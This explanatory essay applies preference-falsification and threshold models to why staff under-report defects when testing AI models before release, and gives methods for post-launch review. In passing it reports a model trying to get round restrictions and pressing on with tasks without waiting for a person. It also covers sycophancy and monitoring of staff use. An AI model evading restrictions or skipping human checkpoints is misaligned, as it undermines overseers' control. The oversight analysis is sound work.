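# Preference falsification in internal AI model testing: how social risk distorts staff feedback, and how to correct for it

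## What internal testing is and why people hold back feedback

Before an AI company releases a model, its own staff use it and report what goes wrong. Programmers write code with it, managers draft memos with it, and a smaller group of dedicated testers spends days trying to make it fail. The software industry uses the term "dogfooding" for the everyday part, in which staff use their company's product in daily work before or alongside its release. (Inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people call it "ant fooding", according to the software developer Simon Willison.) Dogfooding is useful because no written test covers everything that a few hundred people will try in an ordinary week.

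Unlike test scores, staff reports can be distorted by the social risk of mentioning a defect. A report may embarrass a superior, threaten a launch date or touch a contested political question, so the person who noticed the defect may soften the report or never write it. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987 for the general habit of publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private one because of perceived social pressure. So when staff report no problems, the model may be fine, or staff may have noticed problems and not reported them.

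### The stages between training and release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a fairly full account of its review steps in May 2025, after it had to withdraw an update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists four kinds of check.

Offline evaluations are sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality that OpenAI runs on the model without any user present. In spot checks, which the company informally calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking with the candidate model and judge how it feels to use. The company admits that these checks involve taste. Safety evaluations test whether the model meets a minimum bar, and failing some of them blocks the launch. In 2025 the blocking evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (made-up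 facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. For its most capable models and for risky new products, it added red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model on purpose. The last check is the A/B test, in which a small number of real users get the new model and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they use the product.

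Specialists carried out the hands-on stage of testing that OpenAI described in 2025. The list does not include company-wide dogfooding, though employees were surely using the models anyway (a year later, the company could draw on 120,000 recorded employee sessions with coding agents).

The table adds dogfooding and two newer checks, and marks where a defect can go unreported because staff are reluctant to mention it.

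| Stage | Who or what picks up the defect | Does it depend on staff speaking up? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Automated scoring | No |
| Spot checks | Expert testers | Yes |
| Safety evaluations | Tests against a set bar | Mostly no |
| Red teaming | Hired or assigned attackers | In part |
| Small A/B tests | Users' ratings and habits | No |
| Company-wide dogfooding | Any employee | Yes, more than anywhere else |
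| Replay of past conversations | Automated graders | No |
| Monitoring of staff use | Automated monitors | No |

Red teamers get an "in part" because finding failures is their job. An ordinary finding carries no risk for them and probably earns them credit. They still have to decide how severe to call it, and writing "severe enough to stop the launch" is harder than writing "worth a look".

Each "no" applies only to finding a defect. Somebody still has to argue for what to test. In 2025 OpenAI had researchers working on users' emotional reliance on its models, but its release process included no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

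### What has changed since May 2025

In the same post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality problems, as grounds for blocking a launch. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to add an opt-in "alpha" phase with interested users. The bigger changes came in 2026 and concern what happens before and during staff use.

Staff no longer get the newest models straight away. A model that can run commands on a company's own systems can do damage there, so giving it to employees has become a kind of release. Anthropic used to allow internal use as soon as a version looked ready on the evaluations run during training. It kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared with a limited set of partners in spring 2026, out of its internal coding tools for an initial 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about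 a dozen quick assessments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes a similar approach, with new blocking evaluations of the model's alignment and a period of restricted use before wider staff access to it as a coding agent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that with the next version, OpenAI's own staff worked under controls similar to those on outside users.

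Staff use is still needed after these early gates. Anthropic found that its 24-hour window had missed the most concerning behaviours of Mythos Preview, which emerged only when employees later used the model under monitoring. This was partly because giving fewer people access makes any such test safer but less representative of the variety of real work. Similarly, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards.

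Companies also now collect evidence from ordinary use without asking anybody for feedback. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to do this. The company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's reply, has the candidate model write a new one, and searches the new replies for misbehaviour. It studied about 1.3 million conversations this way, with identifying details removed, and its estimates of how often a given misbehaviour would appear after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. It also used the 120,000 employee sessions to preview how a new coding agent would behave inside the company. None of this depends on testers being willing to criticise the model. However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The method also covers only what the company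 decides to look for, in this case 20 categories of misbehaviour plus new kinds of misalignment, so it would not measure a political slant in the model's jokes unless someone had chosen to check for it.

Automated monitoring of live staff use can also catch rare acts, but it can miss problems nobody has written a test for. Anthropic has treated staff impressions and automated monitoring as separate kinds of evidence since at least the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, and the results for Mythos Preview suggest why it needs both. The monitors caught attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's outputs, which is too rare for any one employee to form an impression of. Employees complained that earlier versions wrote dense, jargon-filled prose that even experts struggled to follow. The clearest theme in their feedback on the final version was that it pressed on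 with tasks when it should have waited for a person. Staff opinion is now less important for detecting rare and dangerous acts, but it is still the main evidence on tone, fairness, tact and anything else that has no test yet. Many of the defects that people dislike mentioning fall into this second group.

### Awkward defects

An awkward defect is a model failure that costs the person who names it, whatever the reason. The definition turns on the speaker's position and has nothing to do with how bad the failure is. A serious security hole may be easy to report, because the security team will be grateful. A small lapse in the chief executive's favourite demo may be very hard. The same failure can also be awkward in one team and routine in the next. Four kinds come up repeatedly:

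- Partisan or cultural bias, in either direction. The model will joke about one party's leader and declines to joke about the other's. Where most colleagues lean one way, a tester who says that the model is unfair to the other side risks looking like a supporter of it. This works the same way whichever side the colleagues are on.
- A flaw in an executive's favoured feature. The report is about software, but everyone will read it as a comment on the executive's judgement.
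- A harm that would delay a launch. Three days before release, a tester finds that the model handles users in distress badly. Other people's bonuses and announcements hang on the date.
- A capability that would trigger costly safeguards. Nothing is wrong with the model's answers here; the model is too good at something dangerous, and company policy attaches expensive duties to that.

The fourth kind is the least intuitive, and GPT-6 Astra illustrates how much disruption can be involved. After OpenAI determined that the model might reach the top level of cyber capability in its safety framework, it encrypted the model's files, tightened access, monitored all use of the model with tools and paused any work that did not comply. The first tester to suggest that a model may have crossed such a threshold is therefore proposing, in effect, that colleagues stop work. The case is not itself an example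 of silence, because OpenAI took these steps and published them.

### The main terms in one example

Suppose a company plans to launch an assistant with a new memory feature in nine days. The vice-president for product proposed the feature, has shown it to the board and reads the feedback channel. Twenty employees are testing the feature. One of them, who works in customer support, asked the assistant to draft a reply to a customer, and it added a line about her sister's divorce, which she had mentioned to it four days earlier. She thinks the feature is not ready.

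If she posts that memory is wonderful and she can't wait for launch, that is preference falsification, because she is posting to manage what her audience thinks of her. Not every untruth at work qualifies, since telling a nervous intern that his first test plan was good may just be kindness.

Then an engineer asks in the channel whether anyone has seen the assistant bring up private matters at the wrong moment, and she answers "not so far". This is knowledge falsification, because she has misrepresented what she knows or has seen, and she does it for the same reason as before. It tends to occur alongside preference falsification, since it is hard to keep praising the feature while honestly describing what happened on Tuesday. Knowledge falsification does more damage to a testing programme because the company cannot fix a leak it has never heard of, whereas it can manage without knowing whether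 she likes the feature.

She is more likely to post nothing. This is employee silence, which means withholding a concern, observation or idea from people at work who could act on it. She may well tell her husband or a friend in accounts, but that still counts as silence because neither of them can do anything about the memory feature. Silence is also the easiest course, and it leaves no false statement for anyone to find later.

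Whether a tester reports a problem depends partly on what happened to the last person who spoke up. If a colleague reported a serious bug and the team lead thanked him and moved the release date, she has some reason to report hers. She has a reason to stay quiet if the lead instead asked him, in front of everyone, why he was only raising it now. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can speak up, admit error or disagree without being punished or humiliated. It is a property of the team, not of a person's temperament, so a blunt person may still speak up in an unsafe team and be punished for it.

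Now suppose that twelve of the twenty, like her, privately think the feature is not ready. Each has opened the channel, read the praise and concluded that nobody else minds. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold a view that each wrongly believes is rare. It can happen without cowardice, because each person is drawing a reasonable conclusion from a channel that the others have helped make misleading.

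A person's speaking threshold is the number of colleagues who must speak before that person will. A tester with a threshold of two will write once two others have. If none of the twelve testers has a threshold of zero, none of them will speak. The reporting rate is the share of noticed defects that testers report. If three of the twelve report their incident, the rate is one in four. The company can't calculate this rate directly because it sees only the three reports and doesn't know about the other nine incidents.

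### Unseen, unsaid, unheeded

A product can ship with a defect because no tester noticed it, because someone noticed it but didn't report it, or because someone reported it and was overruled. People outside the company can't tell from the product which of these happened.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two defects that internal testers did not see. In March 2026 the company changed Claude Code, its programming assistant, to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made it keep clearing reasoning on every later turn, so the assistant became forgetful and repetitive. The change passed human and automated code review, several layers of tests and dogfooding. Two unrelated experiments had made the fault hard to reproduce inside the company, one of them by hiding it in most sessions. The second defect that spring was too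 small for testers to notice. A new instruction to keep answers short passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. More candid feedback would not have caught either defect. Anthropic responded by putting more of its staff on the exact version that the public uses and running broader tests on every such instruction. Unseen defects call for remedies of this kind, such as different testers, more realistic conditions, more time and better instruments.

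Defects that employees notice but don't report need a different remedy, because someone at the company already knows about them. The company can make speaking up less risky, or ask for feedback in a way that doesn't expose the person who answers. Published cases are scarce. Neither Anthropic's account of Claude Code nor OpenAI's account of the 2025 update describes an employee who clearly saw the fault and kept quiet. That is weak evidence that it didn't happen, since companies reconstruct failures from their records, which don't show what employees left unsaid.

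Sometimes testers report a defect and the company doesn't act on it. Before the 2025 update to the GPT-4o model, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because of good scores and favourable user tests. An anonymous channel would not have helped, because the testers had already spoken up. It helps in such cases to have a rule for who has to answer a tester's doubt and what sort of evidence is enough to set it aside.

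Mistaking one kind of loss for another wastes money and can make matters worse. If a company adds forty testers to a group where people are afraid to speak, most of the new testers will stay quiet too, and the company will have a longer list of names behind its claim that staff found nothing. If it urges everyone to speak and then overrules them without giving a reason, they learn that speaking up carries risk and brings no benefit, so the next year they keep quiet about defects they would otherwise have reported. A single defect can also be lost at all three points. In the memory example, eight of the twenty testers never saw the problem, nine saw it and said nothing, and three reported it in a week when the vice-president had already booked the stage.

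## How social risk changes what testers report

Nine testers in the memory example saw the assistant bring up private matters and said nothing. Timur Kuran's work describes fairly exactly what they were weighing up. In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) imagined people choosing a policy in a vote where everyone can see how everyone else votes. Each voter has a private preference, which is how she would vote in a secret ballot. She also faces pressure from groups that want her support, and she gets some satisfaction from her own integrity. She misrepresents her preference when she gains more than she loses by doing so. A policy that few people privately want can therefore win strong public support.

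### What a tester weighs

In his 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran sorted these motives into three kinds of "utility", the economist's word for whatever a person values. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, define all three, and they fit the customer support worker from the memory example quite well:

- **Intrinsic utility** comes from the outcome itself, whatever anybody thinks of her. She would like the assistant to stop telling customers about her sister's divorce.
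- **Reputational utility** comes from how other people respond to what she says. The vice-president reads the channel, and her colleagues have been praising the feature all week.
- **Expressive utility** comes from being sincere. She didn't enjoy writing "not so far" when an engineer asked her directly.

For a tester deciding whether to file a report, the three terms combine into a simple rule. She files if

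p × B + E > C

where B is what a fix is worth to her, p is how much her report raises the chance of a fix, E is the value she puts on being truthful, and C is the damage to her reputation. Suppose B is 20, p is 0.3, E is 3 and C is 8, in arbitrary units. The left side comes to 9, so she files. Now suppose the company ignored her last few reports and she lowers p to 0.2. The left side falls to 7 and she keeps quiet, although she is no more afraid of the vice-president than she was before.

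Kuran's own formal model omits p. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989), a citizen weighs only reputation and integrity, because one person in a whole country has a negligible effect on who governs it. That assumption is reasonable for Iran in 1978 but much less so for a team of twenty. Rasmusen raises this objection in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996), arguing that people in small groups know their speeches and votes may well decide the matter. A tester who expects her report to stop a bad launch has a motive that Kuran's model leaves out.

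The 1989 model also leaves out silence. To keep the mathematics simple, Kuran assumes that everyone ends up publicly backing either the government or the opposition, but a tester can choose to give no feedback. In Kuran's formula, the loss of integrity grows with the gap between what a person thinks and what she says, and posting nothing presumably compromises her integrity less than posting praise she doesn't mean. So a feedback channel under social pressure will probably contain few outright lies but be missing a lot of feedback.

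Kuran's theory also predicts that people with the strongest private views lose the most by hiding them. He uses this to explain why some of the Shah's supporters stood by him at great personal risk even after he fell. If everyone in a testing team has the same reputation at stake, the person with the worst experience of a defect should speak first. A contractor whose contract ends in March has more at stake, and may be the last to mention a defect even after seeing the worst failure.

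### Ten testers and one changed threshold

Speaking up becomes less risky to a person's reputation as more people do it, so a tester may wait for others to go first. Kuran argues that this risk falls because members of a movement give one another company, support and a sense of importance, and a bigger movement has more to offer.

Suppose ten testers have all noticed the same defect, and their speaking thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The tester with threshold 0 files a report without waiting for anyone. That report is enough for the tester with threshold 1 to file one, their two reports are enough for the tester with threshold 2, and this continues until all ten have reported.

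If the second tester's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other nine thresholds stay the same, the tester with threshold 0 still files a report. Nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two reports. The average threshold rises from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of testers who report falls from ten to one.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes an imaginary crowd of 100 people milling around a square, all of whom end up rioting. If the crowd differed by a single person, one man might break a window while the rest looked on. Granovetter wrote that newspapers would surely describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens plus one lunatic, even though the two are nearly identical. A manager comparing two testing teams could make the same mistake, praising one team for its candour and treating the only tester who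 reports a problem in the other as a crank.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a quick test for whether a chain of reports will reach everyone. For every whole number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. The altered team fails at L = 1, because only one tester has a threshold of 1 or lower.

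Teams can differ this much by chance. Granovetter supposed that a city's riot thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99% and that crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds would then have nobody willing to start, and another 14% would have one starter and nobody willing to go second. Similarly, if teams of ten testers were drawn at random from a large company where thresholds 0 to 9 are equally common, about 35% would have nobody willing to speak first, and another 13% would have one such person and nobody willing to speak second. Nearly half the teams would therefore produce at most one speaker, even though all the teams share the same company culture.

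The average willingness to act is also a poor guide to how many people will act. Granovetter modelled a group of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with a mean of 25. As he widened the curve without changing the mean, the number who joined rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2.

Real people don't follow thresholds this strictly, so Macy and Evtushenko gave each simulated person a small chance of joining too early or failing to join when their threshold was met. In groups of 100 near Granovetter's critical point, this made outcomes far more predictable, and within 25 rounds almost every group had joined in full. Outcomes in groups of ten still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points after 100 rounds, compared with 27 without the random element. In a small group, there are fewer chances for someone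 to join early at the right moment, and a single unusual threshold leaves a wider gap to cross. A specialist team of ten therefore can't count on someone occasionally speaking out, as a company with a thousand staff using a model perhaps can.

Private conversation can change the result. The altered team above got stuck because two testers were each waiting for a second report. If they discover this over lunch, they can agree to file at the same time. Each then has two other people reporting, which is enough for both of them. The tester with threshold 3 follows, and soon all ten have reported. Michael Chwe built a model around this kind of knowledge in 1999. Its main assumption, according to a University of Illinois lecture, is that people know the thresholds only of those who talk to them.

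Friendship doesn't always help, though. Granovetter simulated the crowd in which everyone had rioted, but gave friends' behaviour more weight than strangers'. For most settings, the most common result was one rioter. A tester whose three closest colleagues all work on the memory feature will see many of the people around her staying silent, whatever the rest of the company is doing.

### How silence misleads the testers themselves

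Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification often occur together, and Ross and Wang argue that researchers have not separated them clearly enough. Preference falsification depends mainly on beliefs about what other people will punish or reward, while pluralistic ignorance, as psychologists first used the term, depends on mistaken beliefs about what other people do. A tester might know that half her colleagues dislike the memory feature and still fear the vice-president. Another tester might fear nobody but keep quiet because he thinks he is the only one with a problem. Accurate figures on what colleagues have seen would help the second tester but do little for the first.

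The two still reinforce each other, because when testers stay silent out of fear, a defect looks rare. In *Now out of Never*, a paper on the revolutions of 1989, Kuran argues that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, themselves included, about the chances of an uprising. A CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure 16 months before his fall, and even Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that anyone could topple the Shah. An executive who worries that staff are hiding something may therefore learn less than she hopes by asking one trusted tester what the others think.

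Duffy and Lafky (2021) reproduced the pattern in a laboratory game that rewarded players both for expressing their views truthfully and for conforming. Public support for the old majority view could continue after most players had privately abandoned it, because those players didn't know they were now the majority. How soon and how fast the group switched depended on the relative size of the two rewards. A laboratory can't reproduce the influence of a senior executive, but the experiment shows that false consensus doesn't require threats.

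Private conviction alone may not end the silence. In one of Kuran's worked examples, a fifth of the population wants change as strongly as the model allows, yet open opposition stays at zero because nobody gains by going first. In another, zero opposition and unanimous opposition are both stable, and people switch from the first to the second once they expect more than 20% to oppose. Similarly, a defect in a model under test could get steadily worse, and more staff could become privately sure of it, without anyone logging it in the tracker.

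Over time, people may stop holding the view they were hiding. In his New Republic review of Kuran's 1995 book, Cass Sunstein describes Kuran's account of how "unthinkable" ideas become "unthought". Dissenters tire of disagreeing with everyone and drift towards the public view, and newcomers never hear the objection. This can happen to testers, because new ones learn what counts as a defect partly by reading old reports. If nobody has ever logged a slanted joke, a newcomer may read one and not recognize it as a defect. Making it safer to speak will not bring out defects that testers no longer notice.

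### What silence is worth

If ten testers use a model and report no problems, that may be strong evidence that the model is sound or almost no evidence at all, depending on how readily those testers report problems. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that the model has a certain serious defect. Ten testers work independently. Each has a 50% chance of noticing the defect if it exists, and none reports a defect that isn't there.

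If the reporting rate is 90%, the chance that a given tester both notices and reports a real defect is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so she stays silent with probability 0.55. The chance that all ten stay silent about a real defect is 0.55 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.0025. If there is no defect they are certain to be silent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

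chance of a defect after silence = (0.2 × 0.0025) ÷ (0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06%

With a reporting rate of 10%, each tester stays silent about a defect with probability 0.95, and all ten stay silent about 60% of the time. Hearing no reports therefore lowers the estimated chance of a defect only from 20% to about 13%.

| Reporting rate | Chance that all ten stay silent about a real defect | Chance of a defect after silence |
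|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 26% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 60% | 13% |

The 25% row uses the reporting rate from the memory example. More testers can in principle make up for a low rate, but at a 10% rate, silence from about 117 independent testers is only as informative as silence from ten testers at 90%.

Few testers are really independent of one another. Suppose all ten write similar prompts in the same language, so there is a 50% chance that they all notice a defect and a 50% chance that none do. If nobody reports a defect, the chance that one exists is 11% when the reporting rate is 90%, and 14% when it is 10%. Candour makes little difference here because ten people testing the same things find little more than one person would.

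Testers' decisions to report can also be correlated. A 90% reporting rate might mean that everyone who sees a defect reports it on nine launches out of ten, and nobody dares to on the tenth. If nobody reports a defect, the chance that there is one is then about 2.5%, some forty times higher than when each tester decides independently. The tenth launch is likely to be one with a defect that is awkward to report, so the average rate hides the failure where it matters.

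Thresholds alone produce this sort of correlation. The earlier team with thresholds 0 to 9, which seemed candid when everyone had noticed the defect, stays silent whenever the tester with threshold 0 misses it. If each member notices a defect only half the time, the team's silence still leaves an 11% chance that there is one. Adding a hundred testers with thresholds of 1 or more would not change that figure, but adding one with a threshold of 0 would lower it to about 6%.

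All these inputs are assumptions, and the last one, that nobody reports a defect that isn't there, is false for any real bug tracker. The reporting rate also varies with the defect. A team might report 90% of crashes but only 10% of political slants. A lack of reports would then be strong evidence that the model doesn't crash but almost no evidence that it isn't slanted.

### Where the theory fits testing badly

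Kuran wrote about political preferences, but a bug report is a claim of fact, and its truth doesn't depend on how many testers agree. If one tester attaches a conversation in which the assistant leaked a private detail, that report is enough. In the calculation above, it would raise the chance of a defect from 20% to certainty. The team that stalled after one tester spoke up has still done its job, provided somebody reads the report. The teams to worry about are the 35% in which no one is willing to speak first.

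People also have less incentive to follow others in reporting a fact than in expressing a preference. Each extra protester in a revolution makes it safer for the next to join, but the first report of a bug makes a second one nearly pointless, and some teams discourage duplicates. A tester may even stay quiet because she assumes somebody else has already filed the bug. A single report therefore doesn't show how many testers saw the defect.

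Social pressure can affect factual claims too. In Solomon Asch's experiment, subjects matched lines by length after the experimenter's accomplices had given an obviously wrong answer, and about a third of the time the subjects repeated it. But testers seldom argue only about facts. They may agree on what the model wrote and disagree about whether it was unfair, how often it will happen and whether it should stop a launch. On those questions, people are influenced by how many colleagues hold a view, and it is easy to call a colleague oversensitive. Kuran's model therefore fits judgments of political slant and severity much better than reports of reproducible crashes.

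Sunstein has a different objection, that Kuran distinguishes too sharply between "true" private views and "false" public ones. What people say in public is sometimes what they think is right on reflection. A tester may be privately irritated by a joke about a politician she admires, but decide after thinking it over that the joke was fair. Leaving her irritation out of her feedback doesn't hide a defect. An anonymous form that collected every such irritation would have a higher response rate but not necessarily better information. Sunstein adds that some people enjoy defying convention, so for them the reputational term can have the opposite sign. The tester with threshold 0 may well be one of them.

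### Other explanations for the same silence

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described a simpler cause, people's reluctance to pass on bad news, which they named the MUM effect. It doesn't require a hostile majority or a controversial topic. The tester likes the engineer who built the memory feature and doesn't want to be the one to tell him it has a problem.

Researchers have studied the MUM effect in software projects, where staff regularly report that all is well until it is much too late. An article in Entrepreneur, by researchers summarising 14 of their own studies, describes a $22 million computer upgrade at Providian Trust. Employees assured the chief executive who had authorised it that it was making good progress, but the software didn't work, and fixing it cost $36 million. The researchers blame the weak position of employees, who fear that the boss will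 punish them for reporting bad news. Another summary of the same studies, in Carrier Management (2014), adds that staff report less truthfully when the climate is unreceptive to bad news. Even auditors of software projects, whose job is to find problems, have told interviewers that they sometimes did not report them.

This research is closer to AI testing than the work on the Shah is, because it concerns people with salaries, deadlines and bosses. But a status report sums up a whole project, usually one its author is responsible for, while a tester generally reports on somebody else's work, which ought to make her franker. Some of the experiments examine the effect of responsibility. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, by Park, Im and Keil, looked at whose fault the problem was, which matters when an outside vendor is involved, and at how urgent time was. *Reporting bad news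 on software projects* describes a role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea that used an opportunity to shift the blame. Such an opportunity makes the news safer to deliver but no less unpleasant. If people report more when they can blame somebody else, they otherwise keep quiet to protect themselves rather than the listener's feelings.

That points to a third explanation, plain career calculation. A tester may not care at all what her colleagues think and still care who decides her bonus. Kuran's reputational term could include this, but the two costs behave differently. Disapproval from colleagues shrinks as more of them speak up, while a vindictive manager can punish ten people as well as one. (How large this risk is at AI companies is a matter for evidence from staff surveys and dismissals.)

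Some misreporting on projects appears to be calculated. Kelly, in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, quotes the finding that software project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is more than twice as likely to be optimistic than pessimistic. So over 40% of reports are too optimistic, but a fair number are too pessimistic. Reluctance to give bad news can't explain the pessimistic ones, but a manager who wants more time or a lower bar might well exaggerate the trouble. Testers could also inflate a defect's severity so that somebody will finally look at it.

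Experiments can also vary what the boss can find out. Keil, Smith and colleagues, in *Why didn't somebody tell me?*, tested how willingness to report bad news is affected by organisational climate and by information asymmetry, where one side knows things the other doesn't. A tester who only wants to protect herself should be more tempted to keep quiet when nobody else could discover the defect. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, varied how much damage a project's failure would do. Higher stakes raise B in the filing rule above, which should lead more people to report, but they usually also make a defect riskier to mention, because reporting it would delay the launch.

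A fourth explanation, futility, concerns p. The tester has stopped expecting anything to happen when she reports a problem, though she isn't frightened or embarrassed. The researchers in Carrier Management warn that executives who ignore bad news risk creating a climate of silence. Their field calls managers' refusal to hear a warning the deaf effect.

Rasmusen suggests a fifth possibility, that people sometimes conform sincerely because they trust others' judgement more than their own, as diners in a Korean restaurant might let one person order for the group. A tester who sees nine colleagues happy with a feature may decide that she set it up wrongly, and she would give the same answer on a secret ballot.

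The explanations overlap, and one tester may have several reasons at once. They do, however, predict different responses to changes that a company could actually make:

| Explanation | A change that should bring more reports | A change that should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from colleagues | News that others have reported the same defect | Proof that earlier reports led to fixes |
| Discomfort with bad news | Sending reports to someone with no stake in the feature | Keeping names out of performance reviews |
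| Career calculation | Hiding names from whoever decides pay and promotion | Friendlier colleagues |
| Futility | Proof that earlier reports led to fixes | Anonymity |
| Trust in others' judgement | Asking for each tester's view before she reads the others' | Anonymity |

The strongest evidence would come from making these changes for randomly chosen groups of testers using the same flawed model. For instance, a channel that holds each report until a second person files one should help testers who fear standing alone, but should not affect those who think reporting is pointless. Comparing teams that already differ gives much weaker evidence, because a team with a kind manager may also have an easier product.

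Adding scrutiny and watching what happens is also a poor experiment, because the scrutiny can change the behaviour. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, found projects where staff thought the auditors were unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors interpreted this as deceit or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the staff more defensive.

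Existing records can help where an experiment is impossible. If a burst of reports follows the first report of a defect, testers may have thresholds, reporting only once enough others have, or the defect may have first appeared in that day's version. Checking the testers' session logs can settle which. If five of the later reporters had met the defect a week earlier and filed only after somebody else did, the new version doesn't explain their delay. Somebody would still have to ask them whether they were waiting for others to report it or had only just realised that the fault wasn't theirs.

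## How to tell whether a defect was unseen, unsaid or unheeded

When a defect reaches the public, engineers can often find its cause in the code within days, but explaining why the company released it takes a separate review of what testers saw, what they said and who received their feedback. That review should begin while people still remember.

### A review in four steps

Before collecting anything, the reviewer should write the defect down in one sentence, because people will otherwise give answers about different faults. "The assistant is bad with private information" is too loose. "The assistant put a personal detail from an earlier conversation into a message for somebody else" is specific enough to search for. The steps are then:

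1. Collect the dated tickets, chat messages, test logs and drafts of any risk assessment, and note which version of the model each tester used.
2. Ask testers in confidence what they saw, when they saw it and whom they told.
3. Check whether any test, or any tester's ordinary use, could have shown the defect.
4. Trace each warning from the person who wrote it to everyone who received it, and compare the versions if anyone edited it along the way.

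An investigation should start with the records, because a message written before the launch can't have been influenced by what happened afterwards. The search should cover closed tickets, duplicates and casual chat, since someone who is afraid to report an awkward defect may still joke about it to a friend.

The interviewer should come from outside the product's chain of command and start with an open question, such as what bothered the tester about that version. If he starts by describing the defect, some testers will falsely remember it. To check for this, he can also ask about a plausible fault that the model never had. Suppose 12 of 40 testers recall the real defect and eight of 40 recall the invented one. If a fifth of testers will agree to anything plausible, only about five of the 12 really saw the defect.

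Simple arithmetic helps with the third step. If one prompt in 200 triggers a defect and the testers sent 10,000 ordinary prompts, the defect should have appeared about 50 times. It is then hard to believe that nobody saw it, unless the defect is hard to recognise. If they sent only 100 prompts, there is a 61% chance that it never appeared.

The review can also put a number on the testers' candour. Suppose the vice-president in the memory example launches on time and customers start complaining. The logs show that the assistant brought up private matters at the wrong moment with 14 of the twenty testers. Three of them reported it, and in confidential interviews five more admit that they noticed and kept quiet. At most 14 people noticed, so the reporting rate was at least 3 in 14, or 21%. At least eight noticed, so it was at most 3 in 8, or 38%. The true rate in the example, 25%, lies between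 the two. (Two of the 14 hadn't read the assistant's draft closely enough to notice, and four more kept quiet even in the interview.)

Each finding points to a different repair:

| What the reviewer finds | Where the company lost the defect | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| No tester met it and no test covers it | Unseen | Who tests, on which version and with what tasks |
| Testers met it but took it for normal behaviour | Unseen | The examples that teach testers what counts as a defect |
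| Testers noticed it and told nobody who could act | Unsaid | The risk of speaking, or the chance that speaking achieves something |
| A ticket exists and nobody read it | Unheeded | Who must answer tickets, and by when |
| Somebody softened the warning before it reached the person deciding | Unheeded | Whether the original goes up with the summary |
| The person deciding read the warning and launched anyway | Unheeded | Perhaps nothing, or the rule for overruling testers |

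An unread ticket and a softened warning are only loosely "unheeded", since the decision-maker never overruled anybody. They belong in that category because more candour from testers wouldn't have saved the product. The last row reads "perhaps nothing" because a company can be right to overrule a warning, even one that later comes true.

### Allowing for hindsight

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. It affects everyone in a review. A tester who felt vaguely uneasy remembers having been sure. The reviewer reads "images look a bit odd today" as a warning. The manager who launched the model looks reckless because nobody considers the other warnings she overruled that came to nothing.

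Counting those other warnings partly solves this problem. Suppose that over two years testers asked the company to delay 30 launches, the company went ahead with all of them, and two went badly. A launch that testers had asked to delay then had roughly a 7% chance of going badly. Overruling such a request wasn't obviously foolish, though a 7% risk may be far too high if the harm is grave.

The reviewer can also give fifty complaints from before the launch to someone who doesn't know which defect escaped, and ask her to pick the five most serious. If she passes over the complaint about that defect, it probably didn't stand out at the time either. This works only for complaints that someone wrote down, which is another reason to collect the records first.

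### Bard: a loud warning and a launch

Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, is the clearest public case of testers speaking up without stopping a launch. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 set off what the NPR reporter Allyn (2024) called an arms race, with all the major technology firms trying to release their own versions. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023. In a memo to staff, published in Business Today's *Things can go wrong* (2023), chief executive Sundar Pichai thanked the 80,000 employees who had taken part in a company-wide test of it.

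Some of those employees had been blunt. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a note calling Bard worse than useless and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard's answers contradicted one another or were badly wrong on simple facts.

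The note and the formal risk review came before the launch, so this evidence isn't hindsight. Staff had seen that Bard was unreliable and had said so.

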